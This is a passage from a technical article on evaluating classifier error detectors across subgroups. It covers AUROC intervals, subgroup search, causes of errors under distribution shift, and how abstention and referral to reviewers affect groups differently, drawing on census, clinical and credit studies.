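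### What 20 or 30 errors can show

Splitting the test by group leaves fewer errors in each part, which makes the AUROCs less precise. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for the variance of an AUROC θ, measured on n₁ errors and n₀ right predictions, is

[θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). The square root is the standard error, and the plain 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The logit interval does the same calculation on the log-odds of θ and then converts the ends back, so it can't extend beyond 0 or 1. For a measured AUROC of 0.75, the intervals are:

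| Errors | Right predictions | Plain interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 0.62–0.88 | 0.61–0.85 |
| 30 | 570 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.63–0.84 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.71–0.78 |

With 20 errors, even a million correct predictions would narrow the plain interval only to 0.63–0.87. If a detector scored 0.75 in a group with 50 errors and 0.68 in a group with 300, the difference could easily be due to chance.

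These intervals can also be too optimistic. Hanley and McNeil's formula assumes that the scores follow a particular distribution, while DeLong's method estimates the variance from the scores themselves. For each error, it computes the share of correct predictions that the error outscores, and for each correct prediction, the share of errors that outscore it. The spread of these shares gives the variance. The method also works for cross-group terms. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) describes DeLong's method and several alternatives.

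Simulations favour combining DeLong's variance with the logit interval. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that this combination contained the true AUROC close to 95% of the time, even with about 60 people in total. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* found that three other common intervals contained a true AUROC of 0.9 only 88% to 90% of the time in samples of 40 people.

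Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test data, are a popular alternative but unreliable with so few errors. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores, found them too narrow when there were 20 or fewer defaulters. Intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value more often but also included 0.5 more often, so a useful score could look no better than guessing. With 20 errors, an interval that includes 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a detector has failed.

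The share of errors that a detector catches at a fixed threshold is just as uncertain. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, a study of MRI scans, had only 12 malignant cases in its test set. Finding 11 of the 12 gives a success rate of 92%, with a 95% interval from 62% to nearly 100%. A detector that misses none of 20 errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 17%.

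### Searching for groups that nobody chose in advance

A detector may fail in a group defined by several columns together, not only in the obvious groups of sex, race and country. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for such groups automatically. It tries combinations of up to four conditions, such as "married and works more than 55 hours", to find groups where the AUROC is much lower than in the whole population.

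Without safeguards, the search finds mostly noise. On the census table, the five worst groups for an income classifier had AUROCs close to 0, but each had only about 20 to 30 members and none passed a significance test. In each of the examples that Siegl and colleagues list, the rarer outcome occurred only once. An AUROC of 0 in such a group means only that the classifier ranked one person on the wrong side of everyone else.

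SubROC reduces this problem by giving more weight to groups that are large and have a balanced mix of outcomes, then testing each group on separate data. The test compares the group's AUROC with those of 1,000 random sets of people with the same size and mix of outcomes, and corrects for the number of groups tested. With the weights, 77 of the 100 highest-ranked census groups passed, compared with 14 without them.

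The groups that remained were much larger. The income classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on everyone, 0.75 on married people and 0.73 on the 554 people recorded as "Wife". This classifier was trained on data from both sexes, unlike those in the census test, but it still ranked wives' incomes relatively poorly.

They also checked whether the search could find a known weakness by reversing the classifier's scores for 54 people, which lowered the AUROC in that group from 0.90 to 0.10. The search ranked the group at the top when it used AUROC but not when it used AUPR, partly because AUPR depends strongly on the mix of outcomes.

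An evaluator can search for weaknesses in an error detector by using Z as the outcome and the risk score as the prediction, but errors are scarce. The census test set has about 4,900 women, and a 14% error rate gives fewer than 700 errors. Dividing these among the search, the significance test and a final evaluation leaves about 230 for each, enough to find broad groups but not narrow ones. Siegl and colleagues' significance test rejected almost every group when fewer than 2,500 rows were available for the search, so the heart-disease data is too small for this method.

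### A reporting template

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) argue in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* for reporting both within-group and cross-group AUROC in medicine, where clinicians may use a single ranking to choose which patients to treat. The within-group AUROC shows whether the ranking puts the right patients first within a group, and the cross-group AUROC shows whether patients in one group lose places to patients in another. The same argument applies when reviewers work through one list of risky predictions.

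Chang and colleagues also point out that medical records often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, more of that group's sick patients are wrongly labeled healthy. When a classifier predicts "no disease" for one of these patients, the prediction matches the wrong label and counts as correct, so the group's error rate looks lower than it is. A report should therefore state how each group's outcomes were established.

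The evaluator should choose the groups and the threshold before looking at the test results. Five groups give 20 cross-group terms, too many for most tables. Kallus and Zhou describe a shorter version that compares each group's positives with everyone's negatives, and each group's negatives with everyone's positives.

The template below is filled in for an invented detector. In group A, the detector gives a high score to 80% of the errors and 20% of the right predictions, as before. In group B, it does so for 50% of the errors and 10% of the right predictions. The threshold lies between the high and low scores, and the parentheses after AUROCs and misses contain 95% intervals.

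| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 50 | 300 |
| Error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Within-group AUROC | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| This group's errors against the other group's right predictions | 0.85 (0.79–0.91) | 0.65 (0.62–0.68) |
| People flagged at the threshold | 230 | 220 |
| False alarms | 190 | 70 |
| False alarms as a share of right predictions | 20% | 10% |
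| Missed errors | 10 | 150 |
| Missed errors as a share of errors | 20% (10%–34%) | 50% (44%–56%) |

The table shows that the detector works fairly well in A and fails mainly in B. A reader who saw only the pooled AUROC of 0.69 might conclude that it was mediocre in both. The classifier is wrong six times as often in B as in A, but the detector flags slightly fewer people in B and misses half of the errors there. B's scores are too low compared with A's, which is why the cross-group terms are in the wrong order for a group with so many errors.

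## Why errors concentrate in some subgroups

A group-by-group report can show that a classifier is wrong six times as often in one group as in another, but not why. An evaluator needs to know the cause because it determines whether an error model trained on one population still works on another.

Let e(x) be the probability that the prediction h(x) is wrong for a person with record x. A group's error rate is the average of e(x) over its members:

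error rate in group g = sum over x of (share of g with record x) × (e(x) in g)

A group can have more errors for two reasons. It may contain more people whose records are hard to classify, or the classifier may be wrong more often about its members than about other people with the same records.

### Records that are hard to classify

Errors can concentrate in groups whose outcomes are split more evenly. Without useful features, a classifier can do no better than predict each group's more common outcome. Its error rate is then the share of the less common outcome, which is highest when the two are equally common. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes income-prediction data from US states and territories in which 58.9% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans have incomes below the $50,000 threshold. Predicting an income below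 $50,000 for everyone is therefore wrong for 41% of people in California and 11% in Puerto Rico. The sign of this cause is that always predicting each group's more common outcome gives the same pattern of errors across groups as the classifier.

Errors are more common in subgroups where people with the same features often have different outcomes. A group split evenly between two outcomes can still be easy to classify if the features separate them. Suppose 95% of salaried workers with a certain age, schooling and working week earn under $50,000, but only 60% of self-employed people with the same features do. Even the best classifier will misclassify 5% of these salaried workers and 40% of these self-employed people. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it shows as low confidence that matches the actual error rate.

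**A rare outcome can be concentrated in one group.** Black students were 6% of the law students with a bar result but 26% of those who never passed. A classifier that predicts "pass" for almost everyone makes nearly all its errors on students who fail, so its error rate is much higher for Black students. The sign of this pattern is that nearly all the errors go in one direction, which here means predicting "pass" for someone who fails.

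### Gaps in the training data

Errors can concentrate in a subgroup because the training data contain few or no cases from it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a random forest to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under. It classified only 66% of the general population correctly. Young people are easier to classify because most are still studying, and their records contain little information about what affects employment at 50. Retraining with people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. When this is the cause, errors become more common with distance from the training data and less common when the evaluator adds training records from the sparse region.

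**Categories never seen in training.** In the men-only census file, "husband" in the household column almost always occurs together with "married" in the marital-status column, so a classifier can't learn from these men which of the two matters. Suppose being married adds 2 to the score in a logistic regression, and the fit splits this equally, giving 1 to "husband" and 1 to "married". A married man whose other entries give a score of −1.5 then has a score of 0.5, which is a predicted 62% chance of a high income. A wife with the same other entries gets only the 1 for "married", because "wife" never appears in the training data. Her score is −0.5, and her predicted chance is 38%.

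A decision tree that splits on "husband" makes a worse mistake. It treats a wife as an unmarried man and predicts "under" with high confidence, which is wrong for nearly half of wives. An error model trained on men can repeat the mistake by grouping wives with unmarried men, for whom "under" is usually right. A sign of this problem is a cluster of errors on a value that is absent or very rare in the training file.

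### Records that mean something different

**Different measurement.** In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicts unplanned readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The main suspected cause was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After the researchers corrected this, their test no longer found a subgroup with a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs. A typical sign of different measurement is a column whose distribution and relationship to the outcome both seem to have changed.

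**Concept shift** is a change between populations in the odds of an outcome for people with the same record, often because the data omit a relevant variable. For example, the standard census income task has no column for English proficiency, which may affect pay differently in California and Puerto Rico. Concept shift shows up as a difference in error rates between people from the two populations who have matching records and whose outcomes were measured the same way.

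### Under-represented groups don't always have more errors

A classifier can make fewer errors on a group with fewer training records. Women make up a third of the census table, yet always predicting "under" is wrong for 11% of them, compared with 30% of men. Le Quy and colleagues describe a larger census file, KDD Census-Income, in which women are the majority. In that file, 2.5% of women and 10.0% of men are above the threshold, so the same rule is wrong four times as often for men. The law-school data better fits the common belief that classifiers make more errors on groups with fewer training records, but the reason may be the higher failure rate among Black students as well as their small number.

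A classifier trained only on men can be more confident about women than about men, and also right more often. Suppose, for example, that there are two types of record, and that men and women with the same type are equally likely to have a high income.

| Record type | Share of men | Share of women | Earn over $50,000 | Prediction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried, shorter hours | 54% | 89% | 5% | under | 5% |
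| Married, longer hours | 46% | 11% | 60% | over | 40% |

These numbers give about the right share of high earners for each sex, 30% of men and 11% of women. The classifier misclassifies 21% of the men and 9% of the women, and its average confidence is 79% for men and 91% for women. Its training data included no women, but most women have the type of record it classifies best. This may be why three of the four classifiers in the census test were usually more confident about women than about men.

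The logistic regression in that test misclassified roughly 14% of the women, more than the 9% in the example, so the mix of records probably doesn't fully explain the errors. The missing "wife" category or different income odds for women with the same records could account for the rest.

### Why the best models can have unequal error rates

In the invented example, the error rates for the two sexes are 21% and 9%, even though no classifier using only the record type could do better for either sex. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They considered several ways groups can differ, including covariate shift, label shift and changed outcome odds, and found that the best possible predictions did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them.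 They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represents populations that differ.

They also propose a way to test whether a difference between groups explains a performance gap. The evaluator weights the whole population so that its inputs, outcomes or risk scores have the same distribution as in one group, then compares the weighted performance with that group's actual performance. In the example, weighting the men to match the women's mix of record types lowers the men's error rate from 21% to 9%, so the difference in inputs explains the whole gap. If women had different income odds from men with the same record, some of the gap would remain.

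Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to two census tasks, comparing performance across racial and ethnic groups. For income, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance, and adding group membership to the model improved its predictions only slightly. For public insurance coverage, the inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The causes of unequal performance can therefore differ between tasks from the same survey.

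A gap may be avoidable even if the inputs explain it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, a badly fitted model that ignores group membership passes the same test as the best possible model. For example, a model that performs poorly on every record with long working hours will do worse in a group with many such records, and weighting by inputs will explain the gap completely. Even the best possible model is limited by the columns available, so adding a more informative column could reduce the gap.

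### When an error model carries over

For a yes-or-no outcome, let p(x) be the probability that a person with record x earns over $50,000. The error probability is then:

- e(x) = 1 − p(x) if the classifier predicts "over"
- e(x) = p(x) if the classifier predicts "under"

The classifier is fixed, so e(x) changes only if p(x) does. Pure covariate shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so an error model that estimates e(x) correctly for the training population is also correct for the new one, wherever the training data covers x.

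Chen and Xia's proof about records absent from training also applies to the error probability e(x), so even an unlimited number of men's records could not determine e(x) for a record found only among women. The software will still return an estimate, but it depends on how the model extrapolates. Sparse coverage causes a milder version of this problem because the error model has to estimate e(x) from a few cases.

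A correct error model can still have a different AUROC in the new population. In the invented example, scoring every person with the exact value of e(x) gives an error AUROC of 0.76 among men and 0.71 among women. Most women have the same low risk score, so the scores are less able to separate errors from correct predictions. A lower AUROC among women therefore does not by itself show that the error model has failed to carry over. Comparing predicted and actual error rates for similar records is a more direct check.

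Concept shift changes the error probability e(x) itself. Suppose 60% of men with a certain record earn over $50,000, but only 40% of women with the same record do. A classifier trained on men predicts "over $50,000" for both. It is wrong for 40% of these men and 60% of these women, but an error model trained on men predicts a 40% error rate for both.

Suppose a woman's chance of having a high income is d lower than that of a man with the same record. The classifier is then more likely to be wrong about her, by d, if it predicts a high income, and less likely to be wrong, by d, if it predicts a low one. An error model fitted to men therefore underestimates women's errors among high-income predictions and overestimates them among low-income predictions. These mistakes can partly cancel in women's overall error rate, so the evaluator should compare predicted and actual errors separately for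 each predicted class.

Adding a sex column doesn't solve the problem if all the training records are men's, because every woman's record then lies outside the training data.

Label shift also changes e(x), but it allows a correction. If the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, each record's new odds equal its old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old ones. From California to Puerto Rico, the overall odds of a high income fall from about 0.70 to 0.12, a factor of 0.17. If this were pure label shift, a record with an 80% chance of a high income in California would have a 40% chance in Puerto Rico, so the chance that an "over" prediction is wrong would rise from 20% to 60%. This correction requires only the outcome share in the new population, but it is wrong if the inputs typical of each outcome have also changed.

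### Splitting a loss of accuracy by cause

The method of Cai and colleagues estimates how much of a change in error rate comes from different records and how much from different outcome odds. It compares e(x) in the two populations over a "shared" mix of records, which gives the most weight to records that are common in both. If a record has density p in the old population and q in the new one, its density in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). The change in error rate is the sum of three terms:

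1. Moving from the old mix of records to the shared mix, with e(x) as in the old population. This term is large if the new population has more of the familiar records that were already hard.
2. Replacing the old e(x) with the new one, with the shared mix held fixed. This term measures the effect of changed outcome odds.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, with e(x) as in the new population. This term is large if the classifier does badly on records that were rare or absent in training.

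The evaluator can train a second classifier to tell which population a record comes from, then use its probabilities to weight the observed errors, without estimating e(x) for every record. With samples of equal size, each person's weight is the estimated probability of belonging to the other population. A record that clearly belongs to one population therefore counts very little.

The method can reveal a problem that overall accuracy hides. In the invented census example, suppose only 40% of women with the second type of record earn over $50,000, compared with 60% of men. The classifier still looks better for women, with an error rate of 11% compared with 21% for men. The three terms are −8.8, +4.2 and −5.4 percentage points. Women's easier mix of records accounts for the first and third terms, which lower their error rate by about 14 points, while the changed odds raise it by about 4.

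Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment predictions from census data, using three shifts with known causes. The table gives the estimated loss of accuracy in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors in parentheses.

| Training and test populations | More hard but familiar records | Changed outcome odds | Rare or unseen records |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without an education column | 0.78 (0.66) | 6.29 (0.97) | 1.35 (0.68) |
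| People aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.23 (0.38) | −0.01 (0.43) | 17.21 (0.33) |
| Too many people aged 25 or under to everyone | 2.03 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.97) | 5.15 (0.64) |

In each case, the largest term matched the way the researchers had constructed the shift. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so with that column left out, people with otherwise identical records had different odds of employment in the two states. The classifier's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and adding education raised the Maryland figure to 70%. In the third case, the training data included older people but too few of them. Reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

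The near-zero value for changed odds in the second case is based almost only on young people, because the training data had nobody over 25. We can't tell from it whether an error model for young people would work for anyone older. The method doesn't work at all if the populations have no records in common, as would happen with men and women in the census table if sex were a column. An evaluator can leave sex out of the comparison and check whether men and women with otherwise similar records have different error rates, but this requires true outcomes from both groups.

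### Demographic groups compared with states

Liu and colleagues found that classifiers usually transferred well between demographic groups. They trained boosted trees on the largest group in each of five datasets and tested them on the smallest. In the census table, these groups were White men and non-White women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best classifier of the same type for the new group. For example, an error rate of 12% instead of 10% is a relative regret of 20%. Relative regret was small for all five datasets, which suggests that outcome odds were similar across the groups.

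The method of Cai and colleagues divides each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed outcome odds and a part due to changed inputs. It gave very different results for most shifts between places.

| Task and shift | Accuracy loss, in points | Share from changed odds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
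| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income in California, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the share of people aged 25 or under, so its result is mainly a check on the method. They also examined all 169 pairs of populations in these seven settings. Where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changed odds accounted for over half the loss in 87% of pairs. In their introduction, they describe all 169 pairs as having losses this large, but according to an appendix, 169 is the total before the pairs with large losses were selected. They favour missing columns, such as local economic conditions, as the explanation for the changed odds. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time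 Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, gives the same explanation for why changed odds are common in tables.

Liu and colleagues identified English proficiency as a likely missing column for Puerto Rico. They trained separate models for the two places and looked for records on which the models disagreed. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as business and education, where language skills may affect pay. Adding English proficiency reduced the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference for South Dakota, so a column that explains one shift may not help with another.

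The California classifier was right about 71.4% of people in Puerto Rico, while always predicting "under" would have been right about 89.4%. Only 10.6% of Puerto Ricans in the data are high earners. If the test sample had the same share, missed high earners could account for at most 10.6 points of the classifier's 28.6% error rate. At least 18 points then came from predicting "over" for people who earned less, and at least 73% of its "over" predictions were wrong. Little in the California data would have led an error model trained there to rate these predictions as so risky.

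The small regret between demographic groups is encouraging for the census test, but it doesn't establish that an error model carries over from one group to another. If the chance of a high income for a given record is 10% in one group and 30% in another, "under" is the best prediction in both, so the relative regret at that record is zero. But the probability of error is three times as high in the second group. Regret measures whether the classifier should change its predictions, while an error detector also depends on how often those predictions are wrong.

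### Testing for subgroups with large losses

An average loss of accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a series of statistical tests for finding such subgroups in a new population. The evaluator first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, such as 5% of people, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The tests then run in two stages.

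In its first stage, SHIFT runs separate tests for whether changed inputs or changed outcome odds cause an unacceptable loss in any large enough subgroup. Like SubROC, it searches for a subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on the rest. When loss is measured by wrong predictions, the test for changed odds compares e(x) in the two populations, so it directly tests whether an error model can carry over from one to the other.

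If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, its second stage tests whether a change in only a few columns could explain the loss. SHIFT flags a set of columns when the data is consistent with that explanation. In a small sample, the data may also be consistent with several wrong explanations, so a flagged column is only a possible cause to investigate. In the readmission study, the researchers confirmed the problem with emergency visits by checking how each hospital extracted them.

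In simulations with 8,000 people from each population, SHIFT detected a subgroup with changed inputs in 94% of runs and one with changed odds in 56%. The better of two standard tests for differences between distributions detected them in 46% and 26% of runs. Because SHIFT missed the changed odds in 44% of runs, a negative result from a sample of this size is weak evidence that an error model will carry over to another population. The heart-disease sets are far smaller, so a negative result from them would be even weaker evidence.

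Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts public insurance coverage, using 3,166 records from Nebraska and 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana on average, but 19.4 points lower in a subgroup of about half the people there. SHIFT detected losses from changes in both the inputs and the odds of coverage, and flagged the demographic columns as a possible explanation for both.

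Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using only those columns. The AUROC for predicting coverage rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone on all the columns. The 95% intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted update's advantage is uncertain. But retraining for everyone made predictions worse in some other subgroups.

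## Acting on the scores: abstaining, referring cases and collecting data

An organization can use risk scores to decide which cases to refer to a person, or to choose which new records to label before retraining the classifier. Both uses depend on the population. A threshold that refers one case in five in the training population may refer a much larger or smaller share in another.

### From a score to a referral

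If a clinic can review 20% of its cases, the evaluator sets the threshold at the risk score that 20% of cases in a held-out calibration set exceed. The classifier then abstains on every later case above the threshold, and its coverage should be 80%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure coverage calibration.

The 20% holds only for people like those in the calibration set. In the invented census example, a threshold between the two types of record refers everyone who is married and works longer hours, which is 46% of men and 11% of women. If the classifier and threshold came from women's records instead, applying them to men would raise referrals from 11% to 46%, about four times the planned workload.

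The evaluator can correct the referral rate without labels by recomputing the threshold on records from the new population. But referring 46% of the women would mean referring many whose predictions have only a 5% chance of being wrong.

The error rate among the remaining cases can also change while the referral rate stays the same. In the same example, the classifier is wrong about 5% of the people it doesn't refer. If 15% of unmarried women with shorter hours had high incomes, instead of 5%, it would be wrong about 15% of the women it didn't refer, while its referral rate stayed at 11%.

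Referral rates differ between groups in real data too. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) set one threshold to abstain on 20% of predictions about pupils' answers to maths questions. The rate was between 19% and 22% for each gender, but 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this to older pupils getting harder questions. If so, equal referral rates would not be a sensible goal.

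A limit on errors can fail in the same way. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision systems built on language models in nine shifted environments, with a target of at most 10% errors among the cases answered. One system that abstained on uncertain cases averaged 6.4% errors but exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests. A standard conformal method, which controls a different error rate, answered more cases, but 24.5% of its answers were wrong with one of the two language models.

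An organization may want to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage, because a system that refers almost every case can easily meet an error limit. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) works out what this requires under covariate shift. The evaluator needs labelled records from the old population to check the error limit, unlabelled records from the new one to check coverage, and an estimate of how much more common each kind of record is in the new population. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method never issued a false guarantee. It issued a guarantee in 583 settings when given the exact frequency ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them, and refused in the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the odds of an outcome among records with the same features.

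### Referring 500 people from two groups

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, where the classifier is wrong about 5% of A and 30% of B, the group-only score ranks everyone in B above everyone in A. If reviewers can take 500 cases, all 500 come from B, and because everyone in B has the same score, those cases are a random half of the group.

The table compares this score with the earlier detector that flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions in each group. That detector flags 610 people, and the reviewers take a random 500 of them.

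| | No referrals | Group-only score | Detector that works within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People referred from A | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| People referred from B | 0 | 500 | 311 |
| Accuracy on remaining cases, A | 95% | 95% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on remaining cases, B | 70% | 70% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on remaining cases, both groups | 82.5% | 86.7% | 92.0% |

With the group-only score, overall accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 82.5% to 86.7%, but only because a smaller share of those cases are from B. For people in B who still get an automatic prediction, that prediction is no more likely to be correct than before. If an organization reported only the overall figure, the classifier's predictions would seem to have improved.

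### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that even an ordinary confidence threshold can help some groups much more than others. They trained neural networks on five datasets in which the networks could learn a misleading shortcut: photos of celebrities (CelebA), photos of birds (Waterbirds), chest X-rays (CheXpert-device), online comments (CivilComments) and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men, so a network can learn to associate blond hair with women.

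As the networks abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results were worse for the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention:

- On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
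- On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell, because the network's most confident predictions about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence, measured so that a 50% prediction has a confidence of 0, and it is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the rest is the share of predictions with margins above τ, divided by the share with margins either above τ or below −τ.

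Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, raising the abstention threshold increases accuracy if the average margin is positive, meaning accuracy starts above 50%, and reduces it if the average is negative. The gap between the 84% and 60% groups also widens, from 24 points to 27, even though accuracy improves in both. Real margins are often asymmetric, and the theorem doesn't explain the mixed results on datasets such as Waterbirds.

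Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that makes the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. The classifiers did worse than this reference on the worst group. In the two-group example, the reference would give B an accuracy of 76%, compared with 70% for the group-only score. Matching the reference is difficult when the groups' initial accuracies are far apart. Under a condition they derive, predictions with a confidence near 50% would have to be at least six times as common in B as in A, because B's error rate is six times as high.

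Abstention worked better when accuracy was similar across groups from the start. Jones and colleagues retrained the networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell, at a rate close to the reference. But the method needs training records from every group, so it can't help a withheld group until someone collects and labels records from that group.

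### Results and remedies for tables

All five of those datasets are images or text, but Lenders and colleagues found a similar problem in tabular data. On the Folktables income task, abstaining on the least confident 20% of predictions raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it wrongly predicted to have low incomes fell for White men and rose for the other groups. The gap in this error rate between White men and Black women widened to 40 percentage points.

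The margin theory may explain this. Without abstention, the forest identified only 57% of all high earners, so it may have identified fewer than half in some groups. Abstention can make results worse for high earners in those groups, even when the group's overall accuracy is high. The evaluator should check referrals by outcome as well as by sex or race.

Lenders and colleagues' method, IFAC, also abstains on predictions that appear unfair. It looks for patterns such as low-income predictions for Black women in their thirties who work in management, when most people of the same age and occupation in other groups get high-income predictions. For each person who fits such a pattern, it compares ten similar White men with ten similar people from the other groups. If the share of high earners differs by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC treats a low-income prediction as unfair. It then refers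 the prediction to a reviewer, with the reasons, if the classifier is confident, and reverses it otherwise.

On the income task, IFAC reduced the 40-point gap to 20 points, with 80% accuracy. It had a weaker effect on predicting reoffending from Wisconsin court records. Its comparisons require labelled records from the groups it is meant to protect, so, like group DRO, it can't be used for a group withheld from training.

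*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups disproportionately. It proposes abstaining only when the data contains enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. When a subgroup is too small to settle the question, the method relies on the broader groups that contain it. This reduces unnecessary referrals but is risky for a new population, whose outcome odds may differ from the broader group's.

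Newer classifiers still need such remedies. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on the Folktables income task and moved it between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Accuracy averaged 78.1% but was only 64.3% in the worst group. Balancing the classes during fine-tuning raised the worst group's accuracy by just 0.3 points.

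### The costs of referral

The group-only score refers 500 people from B, but 350 of them already had a correct prediction, so they wait for a reviewer and gain nothing. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a two-track process in *Unequal Uncertainty*. In consumer credit, for example, applicants from groups with sparse credit histories more often face a manual review, which takes longer and depends on the individual loan officer, who also can't know whether the applicant will repay.

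They argue that this may be unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, even if the same threshold applies to everyone. They prefer to show the decision-maker every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, which they consider easier to defend legally, though not free of risk. It is still unclear whether a warning leads to better decisions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve.

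### When the reviewer can be wrong

PRR assumes that whoever takes over a case is always right. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the weaker assumption that people decide referred cases as well as they would have without AI. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. Each clinician did this for three patients alone and then for six with an AI model. One group was not shown the model's doubtful predictions and instead saw a message saying that the model deferred to them.

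The results below are for conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that it also withheld.

| | Clinician alone | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%. That rise was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Those who had used similar tools before missed only slightly more treatments than when working alone, but they also differed from the others in age, sex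 and training.

The detector in this experiment was far better than any real one because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. Clinicians still made the correct decision only 55% of the time, whereas PRR assumes 100%.

The mix of referred cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer. A threshold that refers mostly one class, as could happen with the Swiss heart patients, might therefore make reviewers less accurate.

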